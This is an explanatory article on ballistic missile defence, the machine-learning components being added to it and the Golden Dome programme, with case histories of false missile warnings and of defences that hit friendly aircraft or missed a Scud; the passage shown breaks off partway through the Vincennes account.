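# Ballistic missile defence with machine-learning components: hazards from untrusted sensor and weapon-system data

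## How ballistic missile defence works and where machine learning enters

Ballistic missile defence (BMD) consists of the sensors, command networks and interceptors that detect, track and destroy ballistic missiles in flight. A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts under gravity to its target, so a defender who has measured the first part of the path can predict the rest. A missile fired from one continent to another arrives in about half an hour, and in that time the defender has to notice the launch, work out which object is the warhead, choose a weapon, fire it and check whether it hit.

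Computers have done much of the work of missile defence for decades, following rules that engineers wrote by hand. Militaries and their contractors are now adding components that learn their behaviour from training data. Both kinds of software depend on sensor reports, which can be wrong. An enemy can also manipulate these reports, and the crew who receive them may not believe them. This section uses the United States as its example because it publishes more about its system than other countries do.

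### One missile from launch to impact

The boost phase lasts as long as the engines burn, which is three to five minutes for an intercontinental missile. Infrared satellites quickly detect the hot, bright exhaust. Boost would be the best time to destroy the missile, since the warhead and any decoys are still in one package, but the interceptor has to be close by. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that doing this from orbit would take 7,800 interceptor satellites, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. They would have to fly only 300 to 500 kilometres up, where drag limits their life to five years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that even this fleet could engage only 10 missiles at once. No American interceptor in service today attacks long-range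 missiles during boost.

Next, in the midcourse phase, the missile releases one or more warheads, which coast through space for around twenty minutes. Spent rocket stages, debris and perhaps decoys travel with them. A balloon decoy and a warhead can follow the same path because there is no air to slow the lighter object more. Telling them apart is called discrimination.

In the terminal phase, the last minute or so, the warhead re-enters the atmosphere. Air strips away the lighter decoys, which makes the warhead much easier to identify, but by then little time remains to intercept it. The American weapons built for this phase, such as Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense, which can also reach targets just above the atmosphere), are meant for shorter-range missiles. Against intercontinental missiles, the United States relies on Ground-Based Interceptors, which attack in midcourse.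 The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) judged in its fiscal 2025 review, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, that these interceptors can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided the full set of sensors supports them. Their effectiveness therefore depends heavily on the data they receive.

### What happens in an engagement, and what data move

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) divides an engagement into four functions: sense, communicate, engage and kill assessment. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues wrote it as students at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), a US Navy university, and two of them worked for the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which develops most of the American system.

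Sensing covers detecting, tracking and identifying an object. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. In the American system, the first data come from the Space-Based Infrared System, a constellation of infrared satellites. A processing element combines the satellites' observations and sends launch and track reports to C2BMC (Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications), the network that connects the system's parts. C2BMC then directs certain radars, including the Long Range Discrimination Radar and the transportable AN/TPY-2. Five early warning radars, a floating radar called SBX and the radars on Aegis warships add more measurements. Sensor fusion means combining such reports into one set of tracks.

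The second function, "communicate", includes the decision to engage. It takes in a set of tracks and produces an order to engage. C2BMC carries much of the traffic: tracks, tasking for sensors, and cues that tell a radar or a weapon where to look. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, says in *Command Control Battle Management Communications (C2BMC)* that the system has operated around the clock since 2004 and spans more than 30 locations across 18 time zones.

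To engage a target, the system selects a shooter and sends it a launch command. A Ground-Based Interceptor carries a kill vehicle that destroys the warhead by colliding with it. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, the software behind it includes threat databases, a routine that chooses the final aimpoint, and a "target object map", which describes the expected group of objects. So if the ground sensors misidentify an object, the map can pass that error to the kill vehicle.

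Kill assessment means judging whether a shot worked and therefore whether to fire again. In the simulation by Cruz and colleagues, each shot succeeds at random with a preset probability, and firing continues until one does. A real crew must judge from sensor data on a cloud of fragments, and DOT&E lists the models of post-intercept debris among those that still lack validation.

These functions can happen in different places. In Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *A Discussion On Missile Defense Transcript* (2025), Timothy McRae of the MDA describes a test in which a space sensor tracked a hypersonic target and passed the data to C2BMC, which sent them to an Aegis warship's weapon system for a simulated engagement. Weapon systems now use remote data in war too. Collins (2026), the MDA's director, told a House subcommittee that C2BMC had let Aegis, THAAD and Israeli systems in the Middle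 East engage missiles far beyond the range of their own radars. This extends their reach, but a crew that fires on a remote track relies on data it cannot check with its own equipment.

### The tasks for a learned component

Engineers usually build such a component with supervised learning. They collect examples labelled with the right answer, such as radar measurements of an object labelled "warhead" or "rocket stage". The training program computes an answer for each example, measures how far it is from the label, and adjusts a large set of internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the component can take new measurements and return a score, perhaps 0.9 for "warhead". Nobody wrote the rule that produced the score, and the score may be wrong if the labels were wrong or the examples were unlike the real objects.

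Machine learning is hard to apply to missile defence because nobody has a large collection of measured enemy attacks. Flight tests and simulations must therefore supply many of the training examples, and DOT&E has warned since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop new threats faster than the MDA produces test targets and threat models.

*Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence* (Rahman, 2025) describes AI-based defences as systems that keep updating themselves on new data during use. Some learned systems do this, but many do not, because engineers freeze their internal numbers before delivery.

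Six tasks come up again and again in the public material.

| Task | Question to answer | Learned components in public sources, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is something there, and is it a missile? | In development |
| Discrimination | Which of these objects is the warhead? | Proposed; one radar upgrade is ambiguous |
| Identification | What type of object is it, and whose? | Shared identification data planned; role of learning unclear |
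| Threat ranking | Which threat should come first? | Prototypes |
| Weapon assignment | Which weapon should take which threat? | Prototypes; the MDA reports wider adoption under way |
| Kill assessment | Did the shot work? | No named project |

The evidence on detection is limited but consistent. A January 2024 Defense News item listed by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance reports that Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning to help the Space Force sort missile data. More than two years later, the programme in SMD Symposium's *Technology Agenda* (2026) still showed such work only at the stage of conference talks, one on machine learning for steering radar beams and another on "AI-native" sensors for hypersonic missiles.

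Public sources mostly describe machine learning for discrimination as an aspiration, although discrimination is a classification problem and so seems an obvious candidate. Osborn's *Industry Pursues AI for Golden Dome Homeland Defense* reports that companies are still assessing how AI might separate targets from decoys. DOT&E's list of tests includes one possible exception: in spring 2025 the Space Force used simulation to evaluate an "Advanced Object Classification" upgrade to the early warning radar at Clear, Alaska. The name fits a learned classifier or a set of hand-written rules equally well.

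Collins lists a way to fuse identifying features from all the services' sensors as one of several future capabilities. He does not attribute it to machine learning.

Ranking and assignment are further along. Software called a battle management aid ranks threats and recommends which weapon should engage which target. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that it demonstrated its own prototype in August for the planned defence of Guam. In a simulation, the prototype combined data from the weapon systems due to deploy there, applied AI analytics and recommended what to fire at.

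*MDA*, by the contractor OptTek, describes a smaller prototype for the Missile Defense Agency. Its models learned from simulated battles to predict the probability of a kill for each pairing of weapon and target, and a separate optimiser uses those predictions to recommend assignments. If the predictions are too high, the optimiser may assign too few interceptors to a missile. If each interceptor succeeds with probability *p*, and shots are independent, then *n* interceptors all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose the model predicts 0.8. Two shots then leave a 4% chance that the missile gets through, and the optimiser may reasonably send the remaining interceptors elsewhere. If the true figure is 0.5, the chance is 25%. It would probably be higher if both shots relied on the same track, because an error in that track could make both miss.

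Kill assessment has drawn the least public attention. Cruz and colleagues include it in their hazard analysis, but neither prototype's maker mentions it.

Cruz and colleagues wrote in 2021 that air and missile defence "takes place without AI/ML". By April 2026, Collins was telling Congress that his agency was embedding AI and machine learning "across the kill web", the network of sensors, command posts and weapons. He said the work was ongoing and was improving the allocation of weapons and other resources, especially against large raids. This is the best evidence of a shift, and Collins is the official best placed to know. However, the claim takes up only a sentence or two of a budget-season statement and doesn't name any component that uses machine learning.

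Clearer examples of machine learning come from outside live engagements. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency taps AI and machine learning to prepare* reports that C3 AI is to help the MDA model advanced threats quickly under a five-year agreement worth up to $500 million. Collins also described two applications already in service that give commanders readiness data and maintenance predictions. Errors in these systems would cause damage more slowly than errors during an engagement, but a flawed threat model could still mislead the people who test a weapon or end up in another component's training data.

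Public evidence indicates that learned components support the American system and are entering its decision software, but no public source here identifies a learned component that chooses what to shoot in a fielded system. Secrecy weakens that conclusion, because DOT&E puts its fuller assessment in a classified report, and a public report could easily omit a learned classifier inside a radar.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

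The largest planned user of such software is Golden Dome, the US programme for a national missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. It would connect existing defences with new ones, including interceptors in orbit. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the plan that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, presented in September. The first stage, due by 2028, would integrate existing capabilities to defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on national leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add next-generation technology such as directed energy. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the orbital interceptors, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

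The Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's architecture, but it has focused early testing on command and control, where untrusted data matters most. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests, including one in June at White Sands in New Mexico, were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons. A consortium of nine companies is guiding the network's development. The programme's deputy director said the command system "passed with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that few specifics are available. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests included bad data or any machine-learning components.

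Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years and CBO puts it at $1.2 trillion over twenty, but the two figures describe different things, since CBO priced a design it called "one illustrative approach", as PBS News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports. Congress has not yet settled funding for 2027. The current stopgap law expires on 11 December, and the White House has asked for $5 billion for Golden Dome in the next one, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026).

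Orbital interceptors would make the assignment problem much harder. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) describe a scenario with hundreds of apparent launches at once, each briefly within reach of several interceptors, and some of them actually decoys or debris. They see no time for a human to decide on each shot. They support the programme but object that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors without yet specifying the software that makes the decisions connecting the two.

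### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

How much a system relies on machine learning is separate from how much it can do without human intervention. Rahman notes that Patriot and THAAD can already detect and track missiles without human intervention. A system can do this with hand-written rules, while a learned component may only display a suggestion to an operator.

Advisory software recommends an action, and a person gives the order. The Guam prototype works this way, and Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) also presents AI as a decision-support tool for overloaded operators. Supervised software acts while a person watches and can stop it, or acts only in conditions that commanders set beforehand. Fully automated software goes from detection to launch without human involvement. Cruz and colleagues grouped advice and conditional action as "semi-automatic" and concentrated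 on that range because full automation would depart entirely from current operating practice.

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) uses a finer scale, with ten levels, by the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, while at level six it acts unless the person objects within a set time. An operator who does not respond, because they are confused or looking elsewhere, therefore prevents a launch at level five but permits it at level six.

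Jones and colleagues simulated engagements under growing stress, from an easiest case in which people made the decisions to a hardest case that was fully automated, and more automation saved time. According to Cruz and colleagues, Jones's team did not expect this benefit soon, because it would require better methods, a great deal of training data and operators who trusted the result. Guetlein has said that Golden Dome could move towards more automation as a threat accelerates.

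### Two opposite errors

A person or machine deciding whether to engage can make two kinds of error. The first is to engage something that is not a threat, such as a friendly aircraft, a decoy, an empty rocket stage, or a track with no object behind it. The second is to fail to engage a real threat. Rahman calls these errors false positives and false negatives. Both appear in Cruz and colleagues' list of sensing hazards, which ranges from failing to detect a threat to mistaking a friendly object for one.

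Suppose a component gives each object a score and the system engages everything above 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches some warheads that would have been missed, but it also sends interceptors after more harmless objects. Raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. Reducing both requires better information, from another sensor or a longer look, and a longer look uses up time.

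Mistaking a harmless object for a threat can also lead to missing a real one. Interceptors used on decoys are not available for the warhead behind them, and a crew that has seen several false alarms may hold fire during a real attack. The right threshold for firing also depends on the weapon. A Patriot battery that fires too readily near a busy air route risks killing everyone on an airliner, while a midcourse interceptor fired at a decoy in space wastes money and depletes a small stock.

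## False warnings of missile attack

The satellites and radars that serve a missile defence also warn governments of nuclear attack, and such equipment has given false warnings almost since it was first used. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and the system reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a commentary on declassified documents. The best-documented cases come from 1979 and 1980, when the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, sent out several false reports of a Soviet attack, and Congress investigated.

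The false warnings below show how wrong data reaches people who have only minutes to act, and how those people found the error. Nobody fired a weapon in response to any of the warnings, and the software followed hand-written rules.

### The ordinary load of alarms

US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) examined NORAD's alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describes how warnings were judged jointly by NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers. Duty officers at the four posts first compared their data in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers and began measures to help forces survive, such as preparing aircraft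 for take-off. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Most of the routine conferences dealt with something real but harmless that a sensor had picked up, or with a change in a sensor's setup. The infrared satellites compared the heat they detected with earlier recordings of Soviet missiles, but other events in the atmosphere or on the ground could look similar. NORAD had to keep the satellites sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so it got many alarms. In the first half of 1980, the command posts held about twelve routine conferences a day and one about a possible threat every two or three days.

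None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, so an officer who always answered "false" would have made no mistakes. The crews' perfect record on false alarms is therefore weak evidence that they would have recognised a real attack.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mt. Hebo in Oregon mistook an old rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, an aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the conference call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the radar had predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast, and that NORAD kept repeating "we have high confidence in the system". The rules required the duty officer to escalate the call to include Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer considered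 doing so but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

Odom also mentioned a "high confidence" report from another radar a few weeks earlier. That track was accurate, but it belonged to a decaying space object. A crew could reasonably trust the radar and the track and still mistake the object for a weapon.

In March 1980 the objects were real Soviet missiles, fired from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Early tracking data gave a wide range of possible impact points, which for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the conference ended after five minutes, once the impact points were found to be in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Nothing had malfunctioned, and the crew had time to track the missiles for as long as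 they needed.

### November 1979: a test on the live display

On the morning of 9 November 1979, warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD was testing software on the computers that ran its live warning system, and a simulated attack appeared on the live display.

Newspapers reported that someone had caused NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 by loading a training tape by mistake, and many later accounts repeat this. The National Security Archive calls that explanation a distortion. Nobody established how the simulated attack data got into the live warning system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

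*NORAD False Alarm*, a set of memos by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), contains the Pentagon's account to President Carter. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. They began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. However, SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there had noticed contradictions. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

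Brown reported that the conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes and the flow of test data into the live system at three. The six- and eight-minute counts may end at different steps. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president. Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone to a higher level of alert, but Geoffrey Forden of MIT writes that crews in the missile launch centres received a preliminary warning (Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*). Both accounts could be true if the crews received the warning but no order to raise their alert level.

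NORAD first banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance warning, then built a separate test facility for $16 million. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that this kind of alarm should not recur, since NORAD no longer ran tests on the live system.

The incident strongly supports keeping test data apart from live data, partly because nobody found the exact cause. A test scenario that is not on the live computers cannot reach their displays, whatever the fault. NORAD had seen the danger before the incident and asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

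### June 1980: a chip that changed zeros to twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the messages began to fail. It randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

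The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. The timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the one in *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter.

| Time after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (about 2:26 a.m. in Washington) | SAC's screen shows two missiles launched from submarines |
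| 18 seconds | The number rises; it soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

When SAC called NORAD about the first missiles, NORAD's staff saw nothing wrong. Their own screen received its data by another route, so they could not see what they were sending to everyone else. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

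Ending the alarm still took half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under the rules for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

Engineers then added software to catch the error, and NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. On the afternoon of 6 June, false missiles appeared again. The new software did not stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The alert lasted 17 minutes. GAO lists it as another threat assessment conference, but Hart and Goldwater do not. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, records that officers kept it from reaching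 that level.

NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Investigators settled on a chip as the cause, although Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests.

NORAD's permanent changes dealt with more than the chip. It gave its line checks a separate format with no field for the number of missiles. It installed a display of its outgoing messages and wrote software to compare each message with the data used to produce it. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the message's contents and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result means that the message was altered in transit.

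GAO blamed the June alarms on insufficient checking of outgoing messages. That seems right, because chips fail in any large system and a warning network has to keep working when they do. But such checks can show only that a message arrived unchanged, not that its contents are true. The November test scenario could have passed a redundancy check.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

In the false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors worked and the error arose later in the warning system. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 occurred because a satellite falsely detected missiles.

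While American warning satellites looked down on the whole Earth, Soviet ones watched US missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. Forden explains that the Soviet designers chose this view to reduce false alarms from sunlit clouds and snow. But shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up in a way that maximised reflection from high clouds, and the system reported several launches. The system had been operating only since the previous year, and this may have been the first time the alignment occurred.

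The physical explanation is fairly secure because outsiders can calculate where the sun and the satellite were. There is much less evidence about what happened in the control bunker. The Soviet Union published nothing like the Hart-Goldwater report, and the usual account comes from press interviews with the officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. He said he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, so he refused to pass the alarm to his superiors.

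The duration of this alarm is also uncertain. Forden estimates that it and three others probably lasted less than ten minutes each, but one of those three, the alarm of 3 June 1980, lasted more than half an hour according to the Pentagon.

Nobody can show from the public record whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, although popular accounts say he did. He prevented one only if his superiors would otherwise have believed the alarm and ordered a launch. Forden suggests that they may not have wanted to start a war based on a warning from a new and unusual system. Petrov's judgement was correct and may have mattered a great deal.

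His reasoning would also be dangerous in missile defence, because he expected a real American attack to be massive. An attack by a small nuclear power could consist of five missiles, or even one, so a small number would be no reason to doubt a warning.

The Soviet Union apparently added satellites in a different orbit to view the missile fields from a second angle, so that at least one satellite could watch without glare. A different kind of sensor can also help. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought that a Norwegian research rocket resembled an American Trident missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the device that connected him to his military advisers. Forden infers that Russia's satellites showed Yeltsin that no mass attack was following. A second sensor gives less protection if the same cause can fool both.

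### Hawaii, 2018: a drill that reached the public

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones and broadcasters a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, although no sensor had detected one. The warning ended with the words "this is not a drill".

During an exercise at the agency, a supervisor played a recorded message that was identified as an exercise but also contained the phrase "this is not a drill". One employee believed the threat was real and sent the public alert, while colleagues understood it was practice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US alerting systems, investigated. At first its staff could not rule out that the employee had known it was a drill and sent the alert by accident, as Next TV's *FCC* reported. The FCC concluded in its final report that he had failed to hear or understand that it was a test,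 according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

Staff realised the mistake very quickly, but the first official denial on social media took 13 minutes, according to Benton's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, and a correction through the alerting system took 38 minutes. The agency had no plan for withdrawing a false alert, whereas NORAD's false reports had gone to officers who already had a procedure for questioning them.

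The FCC blamed human error and inadequate safeguards. Hawaii's own investigators also named poor software design and weak management controls, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018) reported that the agency had begun working with its software supplier on additional technical safeguards, and that the FCC had advised officials across the country to stop using "this is not a drill" in practice alerts.

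Hawaii's mistake resembles NORAD's earlier ones. In 1979 a simulated attack used the live display, in 1980 a line check used the format of an attack warning, and in 2018 Hawaii's drill used the words "this is not a drill". Each time, one further error was enough to turn test or practice material into a warning.

### How much credit people deserve

After the June alarms, Brown (1980) assured Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. Hart and Goldwater also concluded that the people in the system had correctly judged the errors made by its electronics.

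Officers did question their screens, and in October 1979 one of them avoided an escalation by departing from the rules. But they needed other data to check the screens against. In November 1979, NORAD staff could not tell from the display that the attack was false. Separate data from the satellites and radars showed that it was, and Brown credited those redundant paths. Without them, the officers would have had a realistic picture of an attack and little reason to reject it.

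People who followed their instructions also made some alarms worse. On 3 June, bomber crews started their engines even though SAC already had reason to doubt the warning, because its duty officer had orders to alert the force at any indication of attack. The new rule required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first, and allowed him time to do so. The 28 May fault disappeared after six seconds, before anyone had to make a judgement. In Hawaii, a person caused the alarm, and the software allowed him to send it.

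Petrov's is the strongest case for a person saving the day, and also the one with the weakest documentation.

Investigators disagreed about how serious the American alarms were. GAO wrote that they "nearly caused an international crisis", while Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. The details of June 1980 support the senators, since no bomber left its parking place. But a false alarm can also frighten the other side. After the November incident, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom dismissed this as propaganda in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought that Washington could not really blame the Soviets for worrying, and his own government's complacency disturbed him.

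The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the outcome could have been worse if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. This is plausible but hard to test. He also criticises officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape for problems that lay in the design of the command system. NORAD's rejected request for a test computer directly supports this criticism.

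### What the record leaves out

These are only the false warnings that were caught and later disclosed. NORAD kept no records of false data from computer or communications faults before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate that such faults happened two or three times a year. The alarm of 28 May 1980 became public in 2012. The National Security Archive released documents on further incidents from the same years in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), more than four decades after the events. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD had fixed particular problems but that false events "have not stopped". The record is too incomplete to calculate a failure rate, and the lack of famous cases after 1983 doesn't show that false alarms became rare.

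In a well-known story, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 2,200 Soviet missiles, then cancels the warning a minute before Brzezinski means to call the president. Sources disagree about the date. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, but that alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., according to Forden. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June much better, although none of the numbers in the Pentagon's account of that night is 2,200.

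Because the Soviet Union never attacked, the record of these years also includes only false alarms, with no example of a crew dismissing a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray, erroneous data, but they had no answer. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real alarm.

None of these errors was caused by an enemy. The failed chip produced random numbers, so the reported attack made no sense and the command posts disagreed about it. These were two of the three clues that exposed the error. The 1979 test scenario was coherent, as a deliberate deception would probably be, and was exposed by comparison with the sensor data. If an enemy had also corrupted that data, the comparison might have failed.

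## Defences that hit friends or missed the threat

Nobody fired a weapon in response to the false warnings of 1979 to 2018. In the cases below, crews shot down an airliner and several friendly aircraft, a rocket defence system fired interceptors at gunfire, and a Patriot battery failed to engage a missile that killed 28 soldiers. Investigators have published enough about most of these events for outsiders to trace how a wrong number or a missing signal led to the resulting decision.

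All of these systems followed rules that engineers had written, and none of the inquiries mentions a learned component. Most of the cases concern defence against aircraft, cruise missiles or rockets. Only Dhahran is a straightforward failure of ballistic missile defence, though the Patriot crews who shot down two friendly jets in 2003 were there to stop ballistic missiles. Air defence and ballistic missile defence are hard to separate because a Patriot battery can do both with the same radar, computer and crew.

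### Dhahran, 1991: a clock that drifted

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. Alpha Battery, a Patriot unit guarding the air base there, had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart and never fired at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

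Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be at the radar's next look and marks out an area around that point, called the range gate. The system then processes only what the radar detects inside the gate, and treats an object that appears there as a confirmed Scud. This filtering greatly reduces the work for a slow computer, but if the gate is in the wrong place, the system discards the real missile's echo.

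The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds before using it. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost the remainder and the result came out slightly too small. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. The clock ticks 36,000 times an hour, though, and the loss grows with the count:

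clock error (seconds) ≈ 0.0034 × hours since the last restart

shift of the gate (metres) ≈ speed of the target × clock error

GAO calculated the effect for several running times.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

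These shifts assume a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as roughly Mach 5, which is closer to 1,700 metres a second. That would make the last shift about 575 metres. The gate would have missed the Scud at either speed. According to Patriot officials, the system stops tracking a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent, which happens after about 20 hours.

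The Army had received a warning two weeks before the attack. US commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might unexpectedly shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. The engineers confirmed the problem, corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February.

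Nobody used the Israeli data to calculate when the system would fail, although a range-gate shift of 20 per cent in eight hours implies a shift of 50 per cent, enough to lose the target, in 20 hours. On 21 February the project office told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate. It did not say how long, because officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose targets. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack there.

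The designers had expected Patriot to face Soviet aircraft flying at up to Mach 2, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place for days and faced targets more than twice as fast. The shift is proportional to both target speed and running time, so both changes made an old error worse.

GAO's explanation is convincing because its staff examined the machine instructions and repeated the key calculations themselves. A correct gate might not have saved the barracks, since an interceptor can miss, but the battery had no chance to attempt an interception. Its crew made no bad judgement during the attack, because the system never gave them a track to judge.

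### USS Vincennes, 1988: accurate sensors, wrong reports

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of a Commercial Airliner* (1988). He found that the two conflicted on the aircraft's identity and on whether it was climbing.

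The crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter because of an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) signal. In IFF, a ship or battery sends a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code in one of several modes. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, while Mode II is for military use, and the crew associated one Mode II code with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 answered only in Mode III from take-off until the missiles hit.

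The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, also a military airfield. A crewman on *Vincennes* selected it on his console and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the area from which his equipment read IFF replies stayed over the airport. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered, and that the crewman had attached its military Mode II code to the airliner. The crewman reported a possible F-14 to the command centre. Aegis never recorded a Mode II reply for that track.

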